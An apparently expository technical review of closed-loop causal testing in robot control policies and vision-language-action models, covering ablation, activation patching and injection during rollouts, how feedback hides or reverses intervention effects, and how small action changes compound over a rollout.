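# Closed-loop causal testing of interventions on continuous-control policies

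## What is tested: control policies, internal interventions and rollouts

Closed-loop causal testing examines what the parts of a neural network do when the network controls a robot or a simulated body. A researcher alters some of the network's internal activity as it runs, lets the robot act on the altered outputs, and compares its behaviour with that of the same robot under the unaltered network. The approach borrows from neuroscience, where researchers silence or stimulate neurons in moving animals, and from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides much of that work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose a function for each part, and test the proposal. Interventions on internal activity are used mainly in the last step. They are more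 complicated in a robot than in a single answer from a language model, because every altered action moves the body and so changes the network's next input.

### A robot and its policy

A policy is the network that maps observations, together with any memory it keeps, to actions at each control step. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) trained one for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 36 numbers: 12 joint angles, 12 joint velocities, and three numbers each for the body's linear velocity, its rotational velocity, its orientation and the velocity the operator has commanded. It returns an action vector of 12 torques, one for each motor, with three motors per leg. The simulator applies the torques, computes how the legs and body move over the next 20 milliseconds, and supplies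 36 new numbers. This is called continuous control because the outputs are real-valued rather than choices from a fixed list.

A policy's action can be a set of target joint angles instead of torques. *SENTINEL* (2025) describes a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid that sets target angles for 29 joints, also 50 times a second. A simpler controller running at 200 steps a second then computes each torque as K₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − K₂ × joint velocity, where K₁ and K₂ are fixed gains. A changed target therefore reaches the motors through a second feedback loop. Some policies also receive their previous action as input. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the observation for the four-legged Unitree Go1 has 49 entries, and 12 of them repeat the previous action, so an altered action shows up in the next input even if the robot has barely moved.

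A rollout is one run of a policy in a simulator or on a robot, from a start state to the end of the episode. During a rollout the policy acts in closed loop, meaning its actions change the state it observes next. A test is open loop when the researcher fixes the inputs or actions in advance, for instance by feeding the policy a recording of an earlier run, where the policy's outputs don't affect the next input.

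### Kinds of policy

Locomotion networks are often small. The one in *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) turns 53 observations into 16 actions through three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and keeps no memory between control steps. The ANYmal policy has two ordinary layers followed by a recurrent layer of 128 long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, whose contents persist from one control step to the next. Disturbing such a network for a single step may still affect it several steps later, because the altered memory feeds the next computation.

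Diffusion and flow policies generate actions out of random noise. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out the flow version. Training takes a demonstrated action x₁ and a noise sample x₀ and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

Given the mixture, the value of t and the observation, the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the action. When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches an action. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) uses 50 steps per action for a G1 humanoid. Each action therefore takes many passes through the network. The same observation can also produce different actions under different noise, so a researcher has to hold the noise fixed before attributing a difference to an intervention.

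A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text. The VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, usually along with the robot's joint readings, and outputs actions. The first VLAs represented actions as discrete tokens, the same units language models use for text. Many newer ones have an action expert, a separate part that generates continuous actions from the vision-language model's representations. In π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, the vision-language part has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert 300 million.

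VLAs commonly predict an action chunk, a block of future actions that the robot executes, wholly or partly, before the policy observes again. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the policy's output as a sequence of h actions computed from one image, one set of joint readings and one prompt. The robot runs open loop while it executes a chunk, so an error in the chunk can affect many control steps before the policy receives a new observation and can correct it.

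### Ablation, patching and injection

Activations are the numbers that a network's units compute for a given input. An intervention deliberately changes a policy's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The intact policy is the network without this change, and the intervened policy is the network with it.

Ablation removes a component's signal, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Patching replaces activations in one run, the recipient, with activations recorded in another, the donor. Their example is a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark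 is the Colosseum. Ablation destroys all of this information. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same, so if the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activations carry information about which landmark it is.

The whole experiment takes three forward passes (computations from input to output). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a similar pair of prompts: one pass records the donor, one runs the recipient unchanged, and one runs the recipient with the patch. These are often enough because the prompt is chosen so that one token shows the result, the correct token is known beforehand, and one pass produces it. (Longer text does involve a loop, since the model appends each token to its input and runs again.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action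 Models* lists the single pass and the verifiable target token among seven properties of text models on which the usual tools depend. A VLA lacks between two and six of these properties, depending on its design, but the tools still produce plausible numbers. There is usually no single correct torque or gripper position to check against, since a reach that differs from the demonstrated one by a centimetre may still pick up the cup.

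Injection is patching repeated at every step of a rollout. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, record the activations of chosen layers throughout a successful rollout of one task. They then run a second task and, at each time step, overwrite the same layers' activations with the recorded values for that step. The cameras still supply images of the second scene. If the second rollout outlasts the recording, the policy runs unmodified for the remaining steps.

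### One ablation over three control steps

Suppose the simulated ANYmal is walking forward when a researcher starts holding one unit of its network at that unit's average value. The torques in this example are invented.

At the first step, the intact and intervened policies receive the same observation of 36 numbers, but the intervened policy commands 2 newton-metres less torque at the left front knee. The researcher could have found this difference without a moving robot by running both policies on a stored observation.

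Twenty milliseconds later, the knee has bent a little further than it otherwise would have. Its velocity is also different, and the body's tilt and downward speed differ slightly. The intervened policy now computes its action without the unit and from a different observation. Removing the unit still lowers the torque by 2 newton-metres, but the network's response to the extra bend in the knee raises it by 3, so the torque is 1 newton-metre higher than the intact policy's at the same moment of its own run.

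By the third step, the leg has received too little torque and then too much, and the foot may land a step early. The recurrent layer's state still reflects a sag that never happened in the intact run. Comparing the two actions no longer isolates the effect of the ablated unit, because the two robots now have different physical and recurrent states. Feedback may then cancel the disturbance, or each small error may lead to states that produce further errors, which roboticists call compounding error.

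Two quantities need separate names here. The one-step effect is the change in the action when the researcher applies the intervention at a given recorded state and does not execute the action. If f is the intact policy, f′ the intervened one and o the recorded observation, it is

f′(o) − f(o),

with the same memory and the same noise in both terms. The rollout effect is the change in behaviour or success when the intervened policy acts in closed loop: how much less far the robot walks, say, or how much more often it falls. It belongs to a whole run, or to the average of many, and it depends on the body, the floor and the task as well as on the network. Researchers estimate it best from paired rollouts, in which both versions of the policy share start state, random seeds and disturbances.

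Current studies of VLAs report both one-step effects and results on complete tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi patched π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 steps drawn from recorded demonstrations, so their results are one-step effects. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies patches only to the first time step of each episode. It later reports complete tasks, but these test policies whose internal connections the researchers had pruned based on the patching results, not the patches themselves. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the reason for separating the two kinds of result, which is that a VLA's representations, unlike a language model's, are coupled to actions that change the physical state.

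### From a virtual rodent to vision-language-action models

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between DeepMind and Harvard neuroscientists, is an early case of internal interventions judged by behaviour. The team built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a small camera on its head and sensors for posture and touch. They trained a single network to run along a corridor with gaps, forage in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl and perform a "two-tap" task, in which the rat touches an orb twice with a forepaw, 700 to 900 milliseconds apart.

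The network had two recurrent stages. A core module received the encoded sensory input and learned to predict future reward. One to three further layers then turned its output into movements. Merel and colleagues call these the policy layers, but this report uses "motor layers" to avoid confusion with the policy as a whole.

The ablations used two trained networks, each with a habitual movement for reaching the orb, either a rear or a spinning jump. The researchers ranked units by how strongly their activity varied during that movement, then clamped the top-ranked ones to their mean values between the first and second taps. In both networks, clamping motor units impaired movement more than clamping core units. The spinning jump broke down when 64 units of the final motor layer were clamped. When core units were clamped, the rodent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb.

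In a second experiment, Merel and colleagues did the reverse. They overwrote a layer's state with the average time course of activity recorded while the rodent performed a target behaviour naturally, which amounts to injection from an averaged donor. This could make the rodent spin during the two-tap task, which does not call for spinning. The method worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. Stimulating the core rarely produced spins and instead caused sporadic dashes. Success also depended on the rodent's posture and what it was doing at the time.

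The missed orb is the finding that most needed a rollout, because the actions in a slightly inaccurate jump look much like those in a good one, and only the landing shows the difference. The evidence comes from only two networks and two movements, and single representative trials illustrate the failures. Given the architecture, it is also not very surprising that movement survived the loss of core units. The motor layers had direct sensory connections that bypassed the core, and the training signal for movement never flowed back into the core.

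In 2023, Rush and colleagues applied similar methods to controllers for the ANYmal walking robot. They pushed the controllers' recurrent activity in chosen directions and found that it returned to normal in less than half a gait cycle. Pushing it along the direction in which it was already moving shifted the timing of the gait, while pushing it at right angles to that direction did almost nothing. When they set the recurrent state to zero, the controllers that coped worst with physical shoves kept walking, which they interpret as a sign that these controllers relied more on sensors and less on memory. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), ablating cell types in a simulated rat reproduces gait changes known from real animals.

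Work on VLAs followed, starting in 2025 when Häon, Stocking and colleagues clamped individual neurons in two of them, one in simulation and one on a robot arm (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). Many later studies use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features, each ideally with one meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) distinguishes studies that read a policy's representations from those that steer the policy in closed loop. Its own method reads representations, and clamps a feature during a rollout only to verify that the policy acts through that feature. Grant and colleagues go further and treat rollouts as the ground truth for any claim about mechanism. They ran more than 420,000 rollouts across five VLAs and one policy without language input.

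## How feedback hides or reverses the effect of an intervention

Rollouts show how an intervention changes behaviour, but they can also hide its effect. Developers train policies to bring a robot back on course after an error, and a policy responds the same way whether the error comes from a slippery floor or a researcher's intervention. A component can therefore contribute to every action even though removing it barely changes the robot's gait or success rate. A system whose state is a single number is enough to show how this happens.

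### A loop with one number for its state

Let x be the position of a cart on a track, measured from the point where it should stand, and let the action u be a velocity command. With ten control steps a second, the cart moves by a tenth of the commanded velocity at each step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 u(t), with u(t) = −2 x(t).

The policy commands a velocity towards the target proportional to the remaining distance. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t), so the cart closes a fifth of the remaining distance at every step and stays at the target once it gets there.

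Suppose an intervention inside the policy adds 0.5 to every action. At any recorded position, the one-step effect is 0.5. In closed loop the cart starts at x = 0 and moves to 0.05. There the policy's own response is −0.1, which leaves a total action of 0.4, and the process continues:

| Step | Position x | Total action u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
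| 10 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In general, x(t) = 0.25 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) and u(t) = 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ. The cart settles at 0.25, where the policy's response of −0.5 cancels the added 0.5 and the total action returns to 0. Comparing the actions of the intact and intervened policies late in the run would show no difference, although the intervention is still at full strength and its effect now appears in the cart's position.

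The size of the displacement depends on how strongly the policy corrects. If u = −kx, the cart settles at 0.5/k, so the better the controller, the smaller the trace that the same intervention leaves. The action returns to 0 for any k between 0 and 20. (Above 20, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and errors grow exponentially.)

The action returns to 0 only because the cart stays wherever it stops. If a spring pulled the cart a tenth of the way back to the target at each step, the cart would settle at 0.17 with an action of 0.17, so a third of the added 0.5 would remain visible in the action. Memory in the policy can hide even more of the effect. Suppose the cart has no spring and the policy is u = −2x − m, where m is a running total that grows by 0.1x at each step. When the intervention adds 0.5, position and action both eventually return to 0, and the only lasting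 change is that m equals 0.5.

A different intervention halves the policy's gain, so that u = −x. This kind of lesion can go undetected until something disturbs the system. If the cart starts at the target, the intact and weakened policies both command 0, so they behave identically in one step and over a whole rollout. After a push to x = 1, the error remaining after ten steps is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 with the intact policy and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 with the weakened one.

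The actions during these two recoveries are also misleading. Immediately after the push, the intact policy commands −2 and the weakened one −1. From step 6 onwards the weakened policy issues the larger command, because its cart is still further from the target. At step 10, the intact policy commands −0.21 and the weakened one −0.35. Each policy's commands sum to −10 over the whole recovery, because each has to bring the cart back by 1. A researcher who averaged the action over the recovery would conclude that the lesion had no effect, and one who sampled only the later steps would conclude that it strengthened the response.

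### Perfect adaptation and missing correlations

When the intervention adds 0.5, the cart's action shows perfect adaptation, which means that a variable responds to a lasting change for a while, then returns to its original value although the change is still in place. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, illustrate this with a bathtub that fills at a constant rate while water runs out of the drain. Enlarging the drain raises the outflow at first. The water level then drops, which lowers the pressure at the drain, and the outflow declines until it equals the inflow again. Doubling the size of the drain eventually halves the water level but leaves the outflow the same as before.

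The intervention acts on the equation that governs outflow, yet the outflow itself ends up unchanged. The cart behaves the same way, with the action corresponding to the outflow and the position to the water level. Neither case depends on fine tuning. The outflow returns to its old value whatever the size of the drain, because the level stops changing only when outflow equals inflow.

Blom and Mooij show that causal-discovery algorithms, which infer causes from patterns of statistical dependence, can reverse cause and effect when given equilibrium data from a perfectly adapted system. They suggest that this may explain some "causal reversals" in studies of protein signalling, where algorithms have inferred the opposite direction from the one biologists expect.

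In a good controller, cause and effect can even be uncorrelated. Many methods of causal inference assume faithfulness, which roughly means that if one variable causes another, the two will show some correlation unless the structure of the causal graph rules it out. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate this assumption as a matter of course, since their function is to stop disturbances from affecting the variable they control. The simplest example has two equations:

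dO/dt = k(R − P) and P = O + D.

Kennaway simulated a controller for 1,000 seconds with a target of 0, a gain (k) of 100, and a disturbance that varied smoothly at random. The correlation between the controller's output and the controlled quantity was 0.002, although each directly causes the other. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller never senses the disturbance, which influences the output only through the controlled quantity.

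Both numbers follow from the equations. The controller keeps P close to 0, so O has to be close to −D. With R at 0, P is also proportional to the rate of change of O, and a bounded quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change over a long run. For a quantity that varies around 0, the average of O × dO/dt between times a and b is

[O(b)² − O(a)²] / 2(b − a),

which shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Collecting more data therefore doesn't help. For a robot, this means that a weak correlation between a sensor reading and a motor command in recorded rollouts is poor evidence that the policy ignores the sensor.

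Interventions get around the problem of missing correlations, but Kennaway points out that feedback complicates them too. To set a controlled variable to a chosen value, an experimenter has to overpower the controller, driving the controller into a state it would not normally occupy. A weaker intervention only adds another disturbance for the controller to oppose. In another example, Kennaway analyses the cart's arrangement, with the accumulation in the environment and a constant disturbance added to the output. The remaining error is the disturbance divided by k. When k is large, this error may be too small to measure, even though it alone drives the controller's output.

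Feedback can also reverse the sign of an effect. Kennaway notes that a candle beside a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns the heating down. Similarly, if an intervention adds 0.5 to the policy's internal estimate of the cart's position, the policy commands a move in the negative direction, and the cart settles at −0.5. The internal estimate then returns to 0, so a researcher who looked only at that estimate would see no lasting change.

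The Test for the Controlled Variable makes use of this behaviour. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change some quantity. If the quantity barely moves, a controller may be holding it steady, so the experimenter looks for something else that changed in a way that opposes the disturbance. In a walking robot, for example, an unchanged body height after an ablation would be a reason to inspect the joint torques. The disturbance must stay within the size and speed that the controller can handle, or the controller will fail and there will be no control to observe.

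### Compensation through the body and inside the network

In the cart, all compensation passes through the physical state. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of compensation in an attempt to give a Unitree G1 humanoid a protective reflex. When touch sensors detect a collision, a solver computes a change in the joint angles that pulls the body away, and the change goes straight to the motors within 10 milliseconds. The robot's walking and balancing policy runs 50 times a second and has learned to follow a reference motion despite disturbances. It treats the withdrawal as a tracking error and pushes the limb back.

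Wang and colleagues measured this opposition with a compensation score, which is positive when the policy opposes the reflex and negative when it reinforces it. A policy without protection against the problem scored 29.7% and held the struck point an average of 6.74 cm from its starting position between 0.2 and 1 second after the reflex. A policy trained with their full method scored −9.1% and held the point at 11.06 cm. The method subtracts the reflex from the joint angles that the policy receives and adds it back to the policy's output. With this step alone, compensation returned in a less direct form, because the reflex still alters the robot's motion and so changes later observations. They therefore also trained the policy to produce the action it would have produced without the reflex.

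Both policies survived 99.2% of trials and struck the same obstacle again about equally often (58.3% and 59.4%), so counting only falls or repeat collisions would have missed that one policy held a withdrawal about 40% smaller than the other's. The comparison uses two separately trained policies, and the reflex changes motor targets instead of internal activations, but the mechanism applies to any intervention whose effect reaches the joints.

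A network can also compensate internally before it produces an action. The best-known early evidence comes from a study of language models, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the correct answer, and some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the score that the ablation would otherwise have removed.

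McGrath and colleagues detected the compensation by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect counts only what the layer itself contributes to the final score. The total effect is the change in the score after the layer is ablated and all later layers have responded. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information they use. They concluded that a weak ablation effect doesn't establish that a component is unimportant, and that the more important components may be the ones whose removal a network tolerates best. The compensation appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training, which other researchers had suspected as the cause.

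More recent work suggests that part of this correction happens all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has written. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it could make the next layer write in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the network. Amplifying a feature in one layer may therefore have less effect than expected because the next layer cancels part of it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that extreme scaling puts a model in states that never occur in normal use, and that the response to complete removal may have a separate cause. They tested only language models, so a VLA built on such a model would need to be tested separately.

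The effect measured in a one-step test already includes compensation inside the network, because later layers respond to the ablation before the network outputs its action. It excludes compensation through the body, because the robot never executes that action. If the one-step effect is large but the robot behaves normally in a rollout, feedback through the body is a likely explanation, though the change in action may also be irrelevant to the task. If the one-step effect is close to zero, later layers may have compensated, or the component may do nothing in that state. A rollout can't distinguish these two explanations, so the researcher has to compare the later layers' activations with and without the ablation.

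Memory adds a feedback route that is internal to the controller but takes more than one control step. Li, Sarma and colleagues (2023), in *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior*, distinguish the loop through the outside world from signals that flow backwards inside the controller. In one of their models, a limb tracks a moving object, and sensor readings of the tracking error arrive one step late. The best controller uses its own recent commands to correct the outdated reading. Without this internal signal, tracking gets worse as the task becomes harder, and eventually the controller can't stabilise the limb. Li and colleagues were modelling animal brains, but a robot policy that has a recurrent state or receives its previous action could similarly respond to its record of an altered command before the body has moved far enough for the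 sensors to register a difference.

### Ablations that only a push reveals

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) combined internal ablations with physical disturbances in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*. This earlier study used a small network by current standards, but it clearly shows how a lesion can stay hidden during normal walking. They again used the simulated ANYmal and a similar recurrent network, but this policy also received 140 measurements of the ground beneath the robot.

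Rush and colleagues trained four policies, on flat ground or mixed terrain, and with or without random shoves. They ran the ablations on the policy trained with both mixed terrain and shoves. In the test, they pushed the robot sideways at its centre of mass with 3.5 times its body weight for 80 milliseconds while it walked forward on a command of 2 metres per second. The shoves in training had never exceeded 0.24 times body weight in any direction. They think the policy learned to recover mainly by losing its balance on stairs and slopes. The robot survives the push by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side and taking a wider step.

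The push was timed for the moment when the left front and right hind feet touch the ground. The intact policy recovers from a push at that moment almost every time (98% in one set of trials, 100% in others), compared with 54.1% of the time averaged over the whole gait cycle. Near-perfect recovery leaves the most room for an ablation to lower the recovery rate.

To ablate a neuron, the researchers held it at its average over a normal gait cycle. They applied the method to the sensory inputs as well as to neurons inside the network, and tested each ablation during ordinary walking and during the push:

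| Ablated input | Ordinary walking | Share recovering from the push |
|---|---|---|
| Roll rate | No visible change | 0.12 |
| Roll angle | No visible change | 0.55 |
| Vertical speed | No visible change | 0.75 |
| Pitch rate | No visible change | 0.99 |
| Pitch angle | No visible change | 0.98 |
| Sideways speed | More sideways slip | 0.00 |
| Forward speed | Faster walking | 0.78 |
| Vertical part of the gravity signal | More turning | 1.00 |

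Ablating roll rate or roll angle is like halving the cart's gain. A robot walking straight on flat ground rolls very little, so holding these readings at their averages removes almost no information. When the push tips the robot, the same ablations remove information it needs to respond. Ablating the gravity signal has the opposite effect, changing ordinary walking but leaving recovery intact. Ablations therefore need to be tested both during ordinary walking and after a push.

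Zeroing the forward-speed reading made the robot speed up until it fell over. Rush and colleagues describe this as positive feedback, but it can also be understood as cutting the feedback loop. If a policy accelerates in proportion to the gap between the commanded and measured speeds, a reading stuck at zero keeps the gap open however fast the robot goes. The results list the reading as set to zero, although the average forward speed in these runs would have been close to 2 metres per second. Holding the reading at that average would have removed the same information without indicating that the robot was standing still, and the effect might have been much milder.

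A more recent result points the same way, although it comes from retraining and not from interventions on a finished policy. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) describes five locomotion controllers, each trained with one group of its actions held neutral. All five survived every undisturbed episode. Over a grid of disturbances, the controller that could not adjust its footholds survived 66.60% of the time, compared with 77.43% for the full version. Without foothold adjustments, the controller tolerated less sideways disturbance but slightly more downward disturbance, so a test that used only one direction could have got the sign of the effect wrong.

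With all the recurrent neurons in its network ablated, the ANYmal still walked at 1.6 metres per second. By contrast, the simulated humanoid in Guan, Zhao and colleagues' *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) went from 19 successes in 21 runs to none when the researchers reset its recurrent state at every step. The ablation did impair the ANYmal's recovery from the push, and Rush and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible in two ways.

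The first method multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the right hind hip's torque with respect to that neuron, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the torque at that moment. Among the recurrent layer's outputs, four neurons departed most from their normal pattern after the push. Ablating them cut recovery from 100% to 42%.

Gradients were much less useful for the cell state that the recurrent layer carries over from the previous control step. The researchers judged that ablating these neurons in order of their gradient scores did not lower recovery significantly more than ablating them in random order. They therefore used random sampling instead. In each of 400 parallel trials, they ablated a random set of eight neurons during the push, then added eight more at a time until all 128 were ablated. For each neuron, they compared the recovery rates in trials with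 and without it ablated. Ablating just the seven neurons that stood out in this comparison cut recovery from 100% to 3%. Random ablation came close to 3% only when nearly all 128 neurons were ablated.

The seven neurons were identified in one trained policy under one kind of push, so the response to other disturbances may depend on different neurons. Only two of them also stood out in the gradient analysis, and according to Rush and colleagues the other five do not drive the hip movement that the gradients were measuring. A gradient of the current hip torque covers only one joint at one control step. Those five neurons may act through other joints or, because the cell state persists across steps, influence the legs several steps later, when the robot has already begun to roll.

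## How small changes in action grow over a rollout

Feedback masks the effect of an intervention only while the policy's corrections pull the robot back towards its usual course. When the corrections are too weak or in the wrong direction, a change in action that looks negligible in a one-step test can lead to a fall or a missed grasp. The outcome depends largely on the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks at each control step.

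### The growth factor

Suppose the intact and intervened policies start from the same state, and let e(t) be the distance between their states at step t. Let δ be the largest change in action that the intervention causes, b the distance that one unit of action moves the state in a single step, and ρ the closed-loop growth factor. Then

e(t+1) ≤ ρ e(t) + bδ.

Each step multiplies the existing deviation by at most ρ and adds at most bδ. Starting from e(0) = 0, this gives

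e(t) ≤ bδ (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ), or t × bδ if ρ = 1.

For the cart in the previous section, ρ was 0.8 and bδ was 0.05, so the limit is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, which is where the cart settled. With a much smaller bδ of 0.001, the growth factor matters little at first and enormously later:

| ρ | Largest deviation after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | just under 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
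| 1.05 | 0.013 | 2.6 |

At 50 control steps a second, 100 steps take two seconds. These figures are upper limits, since errors in different directions partly cancel.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, write out where the growth factor comes from. For small deviations,

next deviation ≈ (A + BK) × deviation + B × change in action.

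A describes how the body and its surroundings change a deviation when the policy doesn't respond to it, B describes how an action changes the state, and K describes how the policy's action depends on the state. The growth factor is the size of A + BK. For the cart, it is 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.8.

Because K is part of the policy, an intervention can change ρ as well as δ. Suppose an intervention changes the cart's policy from u = −2x to u = 0.5x, which raises the growth factor from 0.8 to 1.05. At 1 millimetre from the target, this changes the action by only 2.5 millimetres per second, and at the target it does not change the action at all. But if two carts start 1 millimetre from the target, one running each policy, then after 100 steps the cart with the original policy is back at the target and the other is 13 centimetres away.

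Predicting such a divergence requires pairing δ with the right ρ. If δ is measured on states that the intact policy visited, as in a one-step test on recorded data, ρ must be the growth factor of the intervened policy. If δ is measured on states that the intervened policy reaches, ρ must be that of the intact policy. Pairing the intact policy's ρ with a δ measured on its own states would predict that the two carts never get more than about half a millimetre apart.

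### Exponential growth in imitation learning

Most of the theory on this kind of growth comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The learned policy differs slightly from the expert, much as an intervened policy differs slightly from the intact one.

The older results are fairly reassuring. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the learner's loss that grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step and never recovers. A first mistake at step 1 then loses all H steps, one at step 2 loses H − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most εH². With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is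 about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task.

This reasoning assumes that the learner usually picks exactly the right action, which is possible when choosing among a few moves but not when choosing a real number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that a learner can come very close to a smooth function and still never output its exact value. Likewise, if an ablation shifts every torque slightly, every action counts as wrong, so ε = 1 and the bound guarantees only that the loss can't exceed the length of the episode.

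Simchowitz and colleagues compare two measures of error for continuous actions. The expert-distribution error is the typical gap between the learner's action and the expert's at the states the expert visits, summed over the episode. The execution error is the difference between the learner's and the expert's expected total cost when each acts in closed loop. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and changes only gradually with the state and action.

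They also need a precise notion of well-behaved dynamics, which they call exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + the sum over k = 1, …, t of C ρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖.

Differences in the starting state and in past inputs therefore fade exponentially, although C allows them to grow at first. The dynamics can have this property on their own (open-loop stability) or together with a policy (closed-loop stability).

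Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the rollout length H, even in a system that is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can make the expert-distribution error as small as some ε that shrinks with more data. Suppose an algorithm returns a smooth, memoryless policy that is deterministic or has randomness that doesn't depend on the state. On some problem in the family, its execution error is then at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. If the dynamics may be unstable on their own, the factor becomes 2ᴴ, and the bound applies to every algorithm and type of policy.

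The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has a state of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. With one choice of constants, and with nobody acting, they evolve as follows:

- System 1: x₁ becomes 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂, and x₂ becomes −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂.
- System 2: x₁ becomes −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂, and x₂ becomes 0.6x₂.

Both systems are stable. In system 1, x₁ would grow without its coupling to x₂. Each expert adds −0.3x₂ to the first equation and also responds to x₁ as its own system requires. The informative demonstrations start at x₁ = 0 and stay there, so they don't show that response. The learner copies the −0.3x₂, which removes the coupling, and has to guess a response a × x₁. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.95 in system 2. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes the magnitude of x₁ grow by a factor of 1.075 per step in both systems. Another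 part of the task is hard to learn exactly and causes a small initial error in x₁, which grows more than a thousandfold over 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a problem of this kind. During training, the learner's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its performance in rollouts got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tested, because the stable dynamics damped the noise.

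If the learned policy and the dynamics together are incrementally stable, the execution error is at most C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ) times the expert-distribution error, whatever the horizon. Here L is the maximum rate at which the learned policy's action changes with the state. The error can therefore grow exponentially only if the loop between the learned policy and the robot lacks this stability.

### How action chunks and noisy demonstrations limit growth

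If a policy's responses to deviations make them grow, letting it observe less often can help. Zhang and colleagues prove this for action chunks. While the robot executes a chunk, the policy can't respond to a deviation and make it worse, and open-loop stable dynamics shrink it. As a simplified example, suppose the policy triples a deviation each time it observes, and the dynamics then shrink it by a fifth at each step. A five-step chunk multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.98, which is just enough to stop the growth.

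Their theorem has the same logarithmic form. The executed chunk must be longer than a threshold that depends on ρ, C and how steeply the policy responds to the state. The chunks must also be ones that a stabilising policy would produce on some model of the robot, even an inaccurate one. The trajectory error, which measures how far the learner's states and actions stray from the expert's in closed loop, is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action doesn't give this protection.

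Open-loop stability often comes from a lower-level controller. When a policy for a robot arm outputs target positions for the hand, a fast tracking controller pulls the arm towards each target and damps small differences. Without such a controller, chunking can badly hurt performance, as Zhang and colleagues found on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Results on how small differences grow in arm policies therefore may not hold for walking robots whose policies output torques.

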